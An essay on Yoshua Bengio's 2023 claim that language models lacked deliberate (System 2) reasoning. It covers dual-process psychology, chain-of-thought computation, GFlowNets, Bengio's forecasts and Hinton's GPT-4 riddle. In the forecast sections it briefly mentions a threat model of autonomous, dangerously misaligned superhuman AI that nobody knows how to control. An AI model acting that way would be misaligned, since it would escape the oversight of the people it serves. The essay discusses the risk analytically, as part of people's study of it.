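# Yoshua Bengio's 2023 claim that language models lacked deliberate reasoning but might soon gain it

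## Fast and slow thinking in people and in language models

In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argued that language models such as GPT-4 had mastered language and intuitive knowledge but still lacked parts of deliberate reasoning. He thought researchers might add the missing parts within a few years. Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, thought the models already understood and reasoned, though less well than people do.

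A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Developers train it to predict the next piece of text and usually train it further to answer helpfully. Bengio used two terms from psychology to describe what such models had and what they lacked. "System 1" is fast, automatic, intuitive thinking, and "System 2" is slow, deliberate, step-by-step thinking, though Bengio used the second term more broadly than most psychologists do. Daniel Kahneman made the terms famous in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. Specialists disputed the distinction before the book appeared and have continued to since.

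### The bat and the ball

Recognising your maths teacher as she walks into the room takes no effort, but finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places takes a learned method and patience, and no likely answer comes to mind beforehand. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, used these examples to introduce the two systems, then gave a problem on which they conflict. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

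A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Most people think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs *x*, then *x* + (*x* + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2*x* = 0.10 and the ball costs 5 cents. Kahneman and Frederick's explanation for why 10 cents is tempting, quoted in the blog post *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018), is that $1.10 splits naturally into a dollar and ten cents, and ten cents is a plausible price for a ball.

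Frederick had several reasons to think that the wrong answer comes first even to people who end up with the right one. On their answer sheets he found "10" crossed out next to "5", but never the reverse. People who answered 10 cents also guessed that 92% of others would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%, presumably because they had thought of 10 cents too. He combined the puzzle with two similar ones into a test and gave it to 3,428 people, mostly university students. A third got none right and 17% got all three. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, fewer than half had a perfect score.

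One of his comparisons is important to the argument about machines. A banana and a bagel together cost 37 cents, and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is the same as before (the bagel costs 12 cents), yet people get this problem wrong far less often. No easy answer comes to mind, so they work it out. Many of those who answer "10 cents" to the earlier problem therefore evidently know the algebra but don't use it.

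### What psychologists dispute

Hardly any specialist fully accepts the popular version of the theory, in which System 1 is quick, effortless, unconscious and prone to error, and System 2 is slow, laborious, conscious and correct. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) write instead of Type 1 and Type 2 *processing*. They dropped the word "system", which Stanovich had helped to introduce, because it suggests two pieces of machinery in the brain. Many different processes produce intuitive answers, from emotional reactions to habits practised until they become automatic.

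They define Type 2 processing partly by its heavy use of working memory, the small store that holds information while a person works with it. It also involves what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, which means keeping an imagined situation separate from one's beliefs about the real one, as someone does when working out what would follow if the ball cost 10 cents. Type 1 processing is autonomous, meaning that it runs without needing attention once something triggers it. Differences in speed, awareness and accuracy typically accompany the two types but don't define them.

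Of the traits that tend to accompany deliberation, accuracy is the one people most often mistake for a defining feature. Evans and Stanovich call it a fallacy to blame intuition for every error and credit deliberation with every success. Intuition works well when practice has taught a person the right response to the available cues, and careful deliberation can still fail if the person applies the wrong rule.

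Some critics hold that thinking varies by degree along a continuum. Evans and Stanovich answer that people do differ by degree in how carefully they deliberate, but that this variation is within Type 2 and doesn't affect the boundary between the types. Their better evidence comes from experiments on belief bias, the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion sounds true. In these experiments, 71% of participants accepted the following invalid argument: no addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. Only 10% accepted an argument of the same form that concluded that some millionaires are not rich people. When experimenters put participants under time pressure or gave them something else to hold in memory, logical accuracy fell and belief bias rose. If the extra burden had merely made the task harder, one would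 expect more random guessing, which would have reduced both accuracy and belief bias.

That pattern is hard to explain without at least two influences on the answer, but it is less clear whether it requires two *kinds* of process. The commentary *Only One?* (2013) argues that Evans and Stanovich's own model, in which a quick default answer stands unless reflection intervenes, looks much like the single-process theory they reject.

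Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, criticized the distinction between two types of thinking on different grounds. The usual account holds that one type of process is intentional, controllable, conscious and inefficient, and that the other is the opposite in all four respects. They argued that nobody had shown that these four properties go together. The forum post *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* relays some of their counterexamples. A skilled typist doesn't monitor her fingers, but she starts typing only when she means to. People can't prevent the thought "10 cents" in the bat-and-ball problem, but it arises only if they intend to solve the problem.

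Evans, Stanovich and three colleagues replied that a dual-process theory needs only one dividing feature, not the whole cluster. In *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), Melnikoff and Bargh objected that a dividing feature which correlates with nothing else predicts nothing, and quoted passages in which their opponents still described Type 2 thinking as slow and demanding. This objection works against the reply's claim taken alone, but is weaker against the 2013 paper, which does predict correlations under stated conditions. Both sides' arguments support caution in applying these terms to machines, since a fast answer doesn't prove that a process was intuitive, or a correct one that it was deliberate.

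More recent work has made the division even less sharp. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023), De Neys criticises the assumption that intuition cannot produce some answers. Part of his evidence, as Dewey describes it in a commentary, comes from experiments in which people must answer almost at once and then get plenty of time to reconsider, so the first answer shows what intuition can do alone. In *Toward dual-process theory 3.0*, Frankish (2023) proposes that System 1 generates and sustains System 2 thinking as well as triggering it. *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning* gives a concrete account of how this might work, in which deliberate arithmetic is a series of intuitive steps with the intermediate results held in working memory. Most people cannot see the answer to 17 × 24 at once, but many can see that 10 × 24 is 240. They remember that result,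 find the next piece and combine the two.

### How a language model answers

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Software turns each token of the user's question into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from other tokens in the text and transforms the result. The model then outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program picks one, usually one of the most likely, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text. Each run of this calculation is called a forward pass and produces one token.

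A language model uses the same number of layers to produce each token, however hard the question is. The token after "2 + 2 =" and the token after "17 × 24 =" each come from a single pass through those layers. If the model has to give the product immediately, it must compute any intermediate results within that pass. This may be possible for short calculations, and the answers to some sums may have appeared in the model's training text. But a single pass can't complete a calculation that needs more successive steps than the layers can carry out.

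Now suppose the model writes "10 × 24 = 240, 7 × 24 = 168, 240 + 168 = 408". That takes about twenty tokens, and so about twenty forward passes. Each pass starts from text that already contains the results of earlier passes, so the model can carry out far more steps in sequence than one pass allows. When it adds 240 and 168, it can read them from the text instead of working them out again. Researchers call such written intermediate steps a chain of thought.

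The record also preserves early mistakes, and later passes build on them. The written steps need not describe the calculation that determined the answer, since the model's layers may reach 408 by one method while the text shows a different one.

Reese (2023), in *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down*, quotes Michal Kosinski, a Stanford professor of organizational behavior who tested OpenAI's models around this time, as saying that they "do not have internal reasoning loops". This fairly describes one forward pass, but a model that writes out its steps has a loop that runs through the text. Riedmiller (2025), in *Exploring the Computational Necessity of Dual Processes for Intelligence*, assigns neural networks as a class to System 1 and programs that follow explicit symbolic rules to System 2. For the same reason, her classification suits a model that must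 answer in one token better than a model with room to write. A chain of thought supplies something like the working memory in Evans and Stanovich's definition, but it doesn't show whether the model can also keep a supposition apart from what it treats as fact.

### What "does it reason?" asks

People who disagree about whether a model reasons often mean different things by the word. Some may mean that its answers are right, others that its answers stay right when the problems become unfamiliar or longer, and others may care about how the model produces its answers, whatever its score. A model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

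Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, describe a test of how well BERT, an earlier language model, could read arguments. For each short argument, BERT had to pick which of two statements was consistent with it. One argument was that felons should be allowed to vote, since a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The choice was between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". BERT scored close to human level, but a research group then noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped predict the correct choice. When the researchers changed the test so that these words no longer helped, BERT's score fell to about the level of guessing.

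BERT's answers were mostly right at first but didn't stay right, and BERT relied on cue words where a human reader would follow the argument. No one could have known this from the original score alone.

The process behind an answer often stays unknown. Riedmiller imagines someone giving an AI assistant a list of household sums. Most of its answers are right, such as 13 + 5 = 18, but it gets the larger sums wrong, such as 6 + 58 = 66, which is two too high. The assistant might understand addition only for small numbers, or it might have memorised the easy sums, and one can't tell which from the answers alone.

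A sound method can also produce a wrong answer, as when a pupil does long multiplication properly but forgets to carry a digit. And a model whose answers held up on every variation might still work in a way quite unlike ours. Mitchell and Krakauer leave open whether statistical correlations on an enormous scale could serve the same purpose as human concepts, and whether it would then make sense to call them shortcuts. They say more firmly that a test that measures understanding well in people may fail to measure it in a model, because the model can pick up regularities in the questions that no person would notice.

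The word "lack" is similarly ambiguous. Saying that a model lacks deliberate reasoning may mean that it never reasons deliberately, or that it sometimes does but often fails to when it should. Frederick's students lacked reflection only in the second, weaker sense, since many who got the bat-and-ball problem wrong could solve the banana-and-bagel problem. Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, makes a related point about psychological experiments in general. We can infer little from a task that sets one mental process against another about how the losing process works when nothing interferes with it.

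The same caution seems right for models. According to Reese, when Kosinski and his colleagues gave GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, one set of trick problems, it solved fewer than 5% of them, but about 30% when the prompt also told it to use algebra. The lower figure therefore understates what GPT-3 could do, though the model was still far from reliable with the added instruction.

The two senses of "lack" also call for different evidence. Solving a single problem without relying on memory or a shortcut would refute the claim that a model never reasons. It would be only weak evidence against the claim that the model reasons unreliably, which depends on how often it succeeds across many problems, including long and unfamiliar ones. Hinton's view that the models reasoned less well than people contradicts Bengio's if "lack" means "never do". If it means "don't do reliably", the two could agree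 about nearly every answer GPT-4 gave and disagree mainly about what would improve the answers.

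## What Bengio claimed during 2023

Bengio had argued for years before GPT-4 that neural networks lacked System 2 abilities, and he had a research programme for adding them to networks. In 2023 he changed his mind about how soon somebody might succeed. He was revising his views that year, and he sometimes wrote as if the models had no System 2 abilities and sometimes as if they had weak ones.

### The programme before ChatGPT

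In December 2019 Bengio gave a lecture titled *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning* at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers. On one slide he labelled System 1 "Current DL" and System 2 "Future DL". On another he asked whether it would be enough to "just get a bigger brain", and answered no, because networks needed far more examples than people do to learn a task and still made stupid errors.

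Neural networks also coped badly with change. TechTalks' *System 2 deep learning* (2019) reports Bengio's example of a driver who can chat with passengers and barely think about the road in a familiar neighbourhood, but has to read the signs and concentrate in a strange city. Bengio wanted networks to manage this switch as people do. Researchers call the ability out-of-distribution generalization, which means doing well on cases that differ systematically from the training examples. It often depends on recombining old ideas. For example, someone trapped in a car may think of breaking the window with a headrest without ever having seen it done.

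Bengio wanted neural networks to do the reasoning, rather than a return to symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules. He thought symbolic systems learned poorly at scale and handled uncertainty badly. The lecture's abstract names attention, a mechanism that lets a network select which parts of its input to use at each step, as a key ingredient. Bengio's group had worked on attention for machine translation, and modern language models depend on it. He proposed a stricter form, in which the network would select a few concepts from a large internal state and work only with those, because useful statements usually connect very few things. For example, "If I drop the ball, it will fall" predicts one fact from another and leaves out everything else in the room.

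*Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) described the programme most fully. An inductive bias is an assumption built into a learning method that makes it prefer some explanations of the data over others. Every method needs some, because many different patterns fit any finite set of examples. Goyal and Bengio wanted networks to learn relations like E = mc², which holds whatever else is happening. An equation such as "this year's GDP is 1.05 times last year's, plus noise" may fit one country's records but fail when conditions change. They thought networks mostly learned relations of the GDP kind, and that larger datasets and more computing were "important but insufficient" for learning the other kind without additional inductive biases.

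Their paper also gives a reason to doubt that conclusion. They describe built-in assumptions as "training data in disguise" and accept that more data can make up for weak ones. They add that even good assumptions may help less when the dataset is very large. The text used to train language models is among the largest datasets, so nobody could know beforehand how far it would make up for the missing assumptions.

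Bengio remained confident in the programme over the following years. AIhub's *#IJCAI2021 invited talks round-up 2* (2021) describes a talk in which he urged researchers to build test sets that deliberately differ from the training data, and presented networks made of modules with few connections between them. In a short New Year piece headed *Yoshua Bengio*, apparently written just before 2023 began, he said that "simply scaling up is not going to fill the gap". He wrote that developers had trained text generators to predict the next word rather than to build an internal structure of concepts and the relations between them.

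### One network doing two jobs

In early 2023, Bengio and his doctoral student Edward Hu described what they thought was wrong with language models in a blog post, *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*. They agreed that scaling worked very well and warned against methods that would hinder it. But the models still made factual errors and behaved unpredictably. Bengio and Hu thought that "further scaling is unlikely to resolve these reliability issues".

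The evidence came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Contestants found a good number of these tasks, many involving reasoning. The results refute the idea that a larger model must be more reliable at everything. They are weaker evidence that making models larger won't improve their overall reliability, because contestants were searching for failures.

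Bengio and Hu define reasoning as asking and answering questions using a source of knowledge. More formally, it means finding the modes of

P(solution | query, knowledge),

which is the probability of a solution given the question and what the system knows. A mode is a solution, or a cluster of similar ones, with high probability. In the bat-and-ball problem the two facts about prices rule out 10 cents entirely. A system that reasoned in this sense would give that answer no probability, however readily it came to mind. A solution can also include the explanation that connects the answer to the question. For most questions there are astronomically many candidate solutions and very few good ones.

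On this definition, a reasoner needs a world model, which holds the knowledge and can evaluate how well a proposed solution fits it, and an inference machine, which finds the solutions. Bengio and Hu used the game of Go to show why the world model can be small while the inference machine must be large. Go has only a few rules. A good world model of Go would extract them from recorded games and contain little else, so it would apply even to positions that nobody had ever played. Playing at champion level, however, takes a very large network, because the player must choose well among a huge number of possible continuations.

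Size helps the inference machine but can harm the world model. Real data are limited, and a large network can memorise their chance patterns along with their rules, which machine-learning researchers call overfitting. The inference machine can avoid this if it is trained separately, because it can also generate questions and answers for the world model to score. Only the available computing power limits how much of this training it can do.

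Bengio and Hu call the result amortized inference, in which the system does the computationally intensive searching during training and answers quickly afterwards. They compare it to a scientist who spends two decades solving problems at school and then works through hard questions in her field much faster than someone who starts from nothing each time.

They wrote that the "Achilles' heel" of an ordinary language model is that "the world model and the inference machine are one and the same". A single set of adjustable numbers both stores the model's knowledge and produces its answers. They thought a network powerful enough to answer well might end up with an overcomplicated world model, which would explain why it sometimes fails in new situations where a person wouldn't. They also wanted the world model to keep several hypotheses open when the data fit more than one, and to represent what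 causes what, for example that rain makes the road wet and not the reverse.

This is a reasonable diagnosis, but Go is a favourable example because its exact rules are short and known. Nobody has a short rule book for medicine or office politics. A world model for those subjects would have to be large and learn from much the same records as language models do. An inference machine trained against it would thoroughly learn any mistakes it contained. Bengio and Hu claimed only that a single network "might have a hard time" doing both jobs, and they reported no experiment comparing a divided system with an undivided one of the same size.

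They also had a more modest short-term plan. Researchers might make the world model inside existing language models more modular and better at representing uncertainty and causes, and get the models to generate an "inner voice" as well as their outward text. The long-term goal was full separation, with both parts learning at once.

### What GFlowNets were meant to do

An inference machine of this kind should offer several good solutions, each with a frequency roughly proportional to how good it is, without listing every candidate. Standard reinforcement learning is badly suited to that, because a network trained to maximize reward tends to settle on one high-scoring output and repeat it. Yoshua Bengio and four other researchers proposed an alternative, the generative flow network or GFlowNet, in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (Emmanuel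 Bengio, Jain and colleagues, 2021). They developed it with the design of new drug molecules in mind.

A GFlowNet builds an object step by step, for example a molecule one fragment at a time. Each finished object *x* has a positive score, its reward R(*x*). Training aims to make the probability of producing *x* equal to

π(*x*) = R(*x*) / Σ R(*x′*),

where the sum runs over all possible finished objects. If only three molecules were possible and they scored 6, 3 and 1, a perfectly trained GFlowNet would produce them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A network trained only to maximise reward would make the first one every time.

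Nobody can calculate that sum when there are billions of possible molecules, so the method avoids it. The method works like water running through pipes from an empty starting point, through half-built objects, to finished ones. The amount that drains out at each finished object equals its reward, and the flow into every half-built object must equal the flow out.

Suppose the first step leads to fragment A or fragment B. A can become the first or second molecule, and B can become the second or third. The flows balance if 8 units pass through A, 6 to the first molecule and 2 to the second, and 2 units pass through B, 1 to the second and 1 to the third. The network picks each step in proportion to the flow. It chooses A 80% of the time and goes from A to the first molecule 75% of the time, so it produces the first molecule 60% of the time overall. It reaches the second molecule through A 20%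 of the time and through B 10% of the time, for a total of 30%. During training, the network only has to correct imbalances at each point. If it removes them all, it produces the molecules in the right proportions.

The flows are needed because some molecules, like the second one, can be reached by several routes. Methods that treat each route as leading to a separate object count such a molecule once per route, so one with three routes would turn up three times as often as an equally good one with a single route. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues point out that this error can become enormous because large molecules have far more routes than small ones.

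Reasoning has a similar structure. People and models build a chain of thought in steps, many different chains can lead to one answer, and a world model could in principle supply the reward. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) describes replacing a search that takes too much computation to run for every question with a difficult training problem. According to *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023), a trained network can estimate in a single pass a sum that would be impossible to compute directly.

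In October 2023 Bengio's group tried the idea on a language model. Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, write X for the question, Y for the answer and Z for the chain of thought between them. The probability of the answer is then a sum over all possible chains:

p(Y | X) = Σ p(Z | X) · p(Y | X, Z).

Useful chains are plausible in themselves and lead to the right answer. A language model can easily score a complete chain on both counts, but it has trouble writing chains in the right proportions because it produces one token at a time and the early tokens have to suit an answer that comes later. The researchers trained a model with 6 billion adjustable numbers as a GFlowNet to address this. The reward was the probability that a language model gave to the question, chain and answer together.

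The team first tested the method on a toy problem, generating random whole numbers between 0 and 100. The original model produced some numbers far more often than others. GFlowNet training reduced the error from 3.37 to about 0.0001, where zero means a perfectly even spread. The team then trained the model to judge whether statements were subjective, using ten labelled examples. It did 10.9 percentage points better than a model trained on the examples in the ordinary way. On integer arithmetic with an external tool, after 50 demonstrations, it beat both ordinary training and a standard reinforcement-learning method by 63%.

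The tasks were small, and so was the model by the standards of 2023. A more serious limitation is that a language model supplied the reward. Hu and colleagues had improved the inference machine but kept an ordinary language model in place of the compact, causal world model that Bengio wanted. If that language model scored a bad argument as plausible, the new training would teach the system to produce it. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether separating the inference machine from the world model would cure unreliability. Researchers have continued to use the method, and *Path-dependent Discrete Amortized Inference* (2026) lists designing molecules, reconstructing evolutionary trees and fine-tuning language models among its applications.

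### From the spring posts to the August essay

Bengio's next posts were mostly about risk. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* he explained why he had signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4. He cited an "unexpected acceleration" and added that he probably wouldn't have signed a year earlier.

He was also more hopeful about the technical problem than he had been with Hu. In *AI Scientists* he proposed training large networks to approximate Bayesian inference, which keeps every theory that fits the data and gives more weight to those that are simple and explain the data well. He admitted there were open questions about how to train such networks efficiently, but thought "the path forward is fairly clear". He thought this approach might eliminate hallucination, the confident invention of falsehoods, and the models'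 difficulty with multi-step reasoning. He added that such networks are guaranteed to approach the ideal answers as they grow and train for longer. The guarantee doesn't specify how large or how long, so it can't be used to predict whether the work will take three years or fifty.

In a third post, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, Bengio still held that evolution had given human brains useful inductive biases that AI systems lacked. But he now thought superintelligent AI, meaning AI smarter than people in all areas, was closer than most people had expected a year before.

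In June he published *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, written as a dialogue with a sceptic. The sceptic begins by saying that current systems are missing fundamental pieces and may need decades or centuries to catch up with people. Bengio agrees that such pieces are missing and lists the System 2 abilities that researchers were working on as "reasoning, world model, causality, epistemic uncertainty estimation". Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. He describes this research as an attempt to "improve" System 2 abilities and, in the next sentence, as proposals to "introduce" them. Only existing abilities can be improved, so he seems not to have settled whether the models had weak System 2 abilities or none.

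Later in the dialogue, Bengio was bolder, saying that language models had become so competent "simply because of scale" that he could imagine the rest of the gap closing within a few years "with minor algorithmic changes". His working hypothesis was that developers would keep the current architectures but train them as inference machines, using new objectives to make them reason, plan and imagine alternatives. The result would still be one big neural network learning from examples.

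A change can be small as an edit and fundamental in its effect, so "fundamental pieces" and "minor changes" need not contradict each other. The central formula of attention, for example, fits on one line, and it transformed the field. Bengio seems to have had something like this in mind when he described the scenario that worried him most, in which someone finds an algorithmic improvement, runs it with the data and computing power already in use, and gets a major jump in intelligence. But a change that looks minor afterward may take decades to find, so calling it minor supports a short forecast only if researchers already have a good idea of which change they need.

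In July 2023, Bengio suggested that language models might soon gain deliberate reasoning. *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), which he presented to a US Senate subcommittee, contains the clearest short statement of his position. He wrote that Hinton believed the necessary ingredients were probably already known, while Bengio and LeCun believed that researchers had mostly worked out the principles of intuitive intelligence but were still missing aspects of cognition related to reasoning. Bengio's own work led him to think that researchers "could be close to a breakthrough on these missing pieces".

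In August he described how he had changed his mind in the essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found enough incoherent output to conclude that it was a long way from System 2. Within a month or two he was more impressed and granted that it usually produced "the appearance of reasoning". With GPT-4, he wrote, "progress on system 2 abilities was apparent". He thought its design was probably not fundamentally different, apart from more computing power, longer training, or more and better data.

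This is hard to reconcile with what he and Hu had written a few months earlier. If scale had probably produced the progress in GPT-4, one would expect more scale to produce more. The most charitable explanation is that Bengio could have been impressed by the improvement and still have thought the model unreliable. Suppose a model gets each step of an argument right 60% of the time, a larger one gets each step right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent. The larger model is far better, but it will get through a ten-step argument without a mistake only about 35% of the time. At 99% per step, the figure would be about 90%, so a great deal depends on where the gains from scale run out. Bengio's 2023 writings gave little evidence about that.

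### Five to twenty years

Bengio's forecasts in 2023 used similar numbers for events that he defined differently.

| Text | What would arrive | When | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio's FAQ, June | Superhuman AI, which outperforms people on a vast array of tasks | 5 to 20 years | 95% |
| Bengio's Senate testimony, July | Human-level AI, as good as people or better on most cognitive tasks | A few years to a couple of decades | None given |
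| Bengio's essay, August | Human-level AI | 5 to 20 years | 90% |

In December, he gave another range in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum. He estimated that artificial general intelligence, meaning autonomous systems that match or surpass people in most or all knowledge work, was between a few years and a few decades away. He was speaking for Hinton and LeCun as well as himself, so the later end of the range may not mean that he had become less worried.

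The June and August figures seem odd together because superhuman AI can't arrive before human-level AI, yet he gave it the same range with slightly more confidence. The likeliest explanation is that he expected the two to arrive almost together. He thought a machine built on the principles of human intelligence would automatically exceed it, because computers can share what they have learned enormously faster than people can through speech, which he put at 39 bits per second. He showed no calculation for either interval, and the difference between 90% and 95% probably means very little. He also described his earlier forecast differently in the two months, as "20 to 100 years" in June and "decades to centuries" in August.

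Bengio's 95% interval left 5% for every other possibility. If he split that evenly between the two ends, he gave superhuman AI about a 2.5% chance of arriving before the middle of 2028 and the same chance of taking longer than twenty years. Yet in July he told the Senate that he was particularly worried about it arriving within five years, because scientists and governments would probably need longer than that to prepare. In August he asked, "what if it was, indeed, just a few years?" By his own estimate, he was asking people to prepare for something fairly unlikely.

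### Why he thought a possibility was enough

Bengio's argument for alarm requires only that language models could plausibly gain deliberate reasoning soon. They had gained intuitive competence much faster than he and many other experts expected. Researchers could name the pieces still missing, and several well-funded groups were working on them. If one of those groups succeeded, he argued, the advantages of digital hardware would soon carry the resulting systems past human ability, and nobody knew how to keep such systems under control. Because laws and safety research take years, he thought work on them should start before anyone knew whether the gap was small.

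Bengio offered readers a formula for the size of the risk. Let P_A be the probability that within ten years people will know how to build superhuman AI at a price a midsize company can afford. Given that, P_B is the probability that someone deliberately sets it a catastrophic goal, and P_C the probability that someone's instructions make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. P_D is the probability that existing defences would then protect us. The risk of catastrophe is roughly

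P_A × [1 − (1 − P_B)(1 − P_C)] × (1 − P_D).

He left the values to the reader. With illustrative values of 20% for P_A, 50% each for P_B and P_C, and 80% for P_D, the risk is 3%. Someone more sceptical about AI progress who puts P_A at 10% still gets 1.5%, which is a lot for a catastrophe. The argument also doesn't rest on System 2 alone, since a reader who was sure that existing defences would hold could accept everything Bengio said about reasoning and still not be alarmed.

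The sceptic in the FAQ raises the best objection to the forecast: researchers often think they are nearing the top of a mountain, only to find another behind it. The same might happen with System 2, because if models gain reasoning, an understanding of causality and a sense of uncertainty, it may become obvious that they lack something else that nobody has yet noticed.

Bengio's reply begins "Very true". He says there may or may not be a major obstacle that nobody sees, and that it is very difficult to know. But billions of dollars were going into the open problems, and he asks, "What if they pan out in the next few years?"

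This argument supports precaution, because a possible unseen obstacle lowers P_A but would have to be nearly certain to make the risk negligible. It does not support his timeline. Someone who finds it very difficult to know whether another obstacle lies ahead should allow a good chance that the remaining work will take more than twenty years, but Bengio's interval allows at most 5%. A much wider interval would have fitted his stated uncertainty better without weakening his argument for alarm.

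In August he supported the case for precaution with a story from nuclear physics. In 1939 Enrico Fermi thought there was perhaps a 10% chance that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, and he considered it conservative to play the possibility down. Leo Szilard considered it conservative to assume that it would happen and to take precautions. Bengio's point is that caution means different things when making a scientific claim and when making a decision. That's fair, though the example favors Szilard because the chain reaction turned out to be possible. A person who prepared for every 10% danger would prepare needlessly nine times out of ten, so the burden of preparing matters. Some of the measures in the FAQ, such as monitoring, reporting requirements and audits, impose a fairly small burden, so even a small risk can justify them. Halting the development of the largest models is a greater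 burden and needs a stronger case.

### His own research as evidence

Bengio twice cited his own work as a reason to expect quick progress, first in the July testimony and again in August, when he wrote that he had spent over two years on "a new approach" to training large networks that "could potentially bridge the system 2 gap". He said this was partly why he reconsidered his estimates.

Bengio may have been too optimistic about GFlowNets, since researchers tend to think well of their own methods, and the senators had no way to check this one. By the summer of 2023 he and his colleagues had used GFlowNets for drug discovery, for scheduling computations and for working out which variables cause which, but none of this shows that a general reasoner was near. The experiment on a 6-billion-parameter language model came out three months after the testimony, and its gains were on small tasks.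 Bengio had also been optimistic in 2019, when the abstract of his lecture described attention and progress in reinforcement learning as "opening the door" to System 2.

Bengio knew of unpublished results, which gives his claim some weight even though outsiders couldn't inspect them. A hopeful inventor may exaggerate how close his method is, but Bengio also had a reason to resist his conclusion, because he found it painful to think that his life's work might be contributing to something very destructive. He acknowledged in the August essay that cognitive biases were most likely still affecting his thinking.

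Leaving Bengio's own research out of his argument is a better test of it than guessing at his motives. The surprising speed of progress, the money, and the number of groups working on identified problems still make it plausible that the gap would close within a few years, and the case for precaution depends only on that plausibility. They don't show that anyone was "close to a breakthrough", and his testimony gave no other support for that claim. His December statement didn't mention a breakthrough. He described the advance from GPT-2, which couldn't reliably count to ten, to models that could write software, and attributed it to systems that were "similar but larger".

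## Hinton's claim that GPT-4 already reasoned

In January 2023, two months before OpenAI released GPT-4, Hinton described language models much as Bengio did. In a radio interview for On the Media's *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, he said that neural networks were good at intuitive thinking and that the big chatbots "aren't so good at explicit reasoning, but then nor are people".

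On 2 May 2023, a day after announcing his resignation from Google, Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that GPT-4 had far more general knowledge than any person. Of its reasoning, he said "it's not as good, but it does already do simple reasoning" (Taylor, 2023, *'The Godfather of A.I.' warns of 'nightmare scenario'*). In October, Scott Pelley asked him on CBS's *60 Minutes* whether GPT-4 understood, and Hinton said he believed that it "definitely understands". He thought that in five years, by October 2028, "it may well be able to reason better than us" (CBS News, 2023, transcript, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks*).

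Hinton was surer about understanding than about reasoning. *The risks and promise of artificial intelligence*, a companion article from CBS News, summarizes his view that the systems can understand and reason, "though not as well as humans". Bengio could have accepted much of this, since he too saw progress on System 2 abilities in GPT-4.

### The house-painting riddle

Hinton backed his claim on camera with a puzzle he had devised. The rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. He wants all the rooms to be white in two years. What should he do?

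The white rooms already meet the goal. The yellow rooms need no work, because they will turn white within one year and the deadline is two years away. Nothing in the puzzle makes blue paint change, so he has to repaint the blue rooms. He can paint them white at any time before the deadline, or yellow during the first year, though yellow has no advantage. The solver has to apply a rule about change over time, compare two periods, and notice that some rooms are best left alone.

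GPT-4 began answering within a second and correctly advised repainting the blue rooms and leaving the yellow ones. It said painting the yellow rooms would waste resources, and warned that if Hinton painted them white anyway, the colour might be off when the yellow faded. "I didn't even think of that!" said Hinton. That warning is the weakest part of the answer, because fading should hardly matter under a coat of white paint. It sounds like sensible decorating advice, and a model could produce it without working out what would happen to the wall.

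The rest of the answer is evidence that GPT-4 could handle a short problem, but it hardly helps in choosing between Hinton's view and Bengio's. A result supports one view over another only if it was more likely under that view. If GPT-4 had a 90% chance of solving the riddle under Hinton's view and a 70% chance under Bengio's, someone who initially thought the two views equally likely should then give Hinton's a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7), or about 56%. The 70% is illustrative, but the actual chance under Bengio's view can't be very low, because he thought the models had a great deal of intuitive knowledge, and this riddle needs only a few short steps, which GPT-4 could write out as it went.

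How a demonstrator picks the puzzle also matters. Suppose someone tries three such riddles and shows only one that worked. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is 99.9% on the first view and 97.3% on the second, so the undecided viewer should end up only about 51% confident in the first view. There's no sign that Hinton did this, but CBS News didn't report how many puzzles he had tried.

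Variations on the riddle would have been more informative. Changing the time yellow paint takes to fade to three years barely alters the wording, but the yellow rooms then need painting. Another version could have green paint turn blue after 6 months, blue turn yellow after another 9, and yellow turn white after another 12. A blue room would then become white after 21 months and could be left alone, while a green one would take 27 months and miss the two-year deadline. A model that had learned the usual form of such answers might still tell Hinton to leave the green rooms, but a model that added up the months would tell him to paint them.

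Arkoudas (2023), in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, analysed GPT-4's performance on 21 varied reasoning problems. That's a better basis for judgement than one riddle, although a sceptic's selection of problems can also mislead. No list of failures could establish the claim in the title, because GPT-4 might still solve many other problems.

### Does good prediction require understanding?

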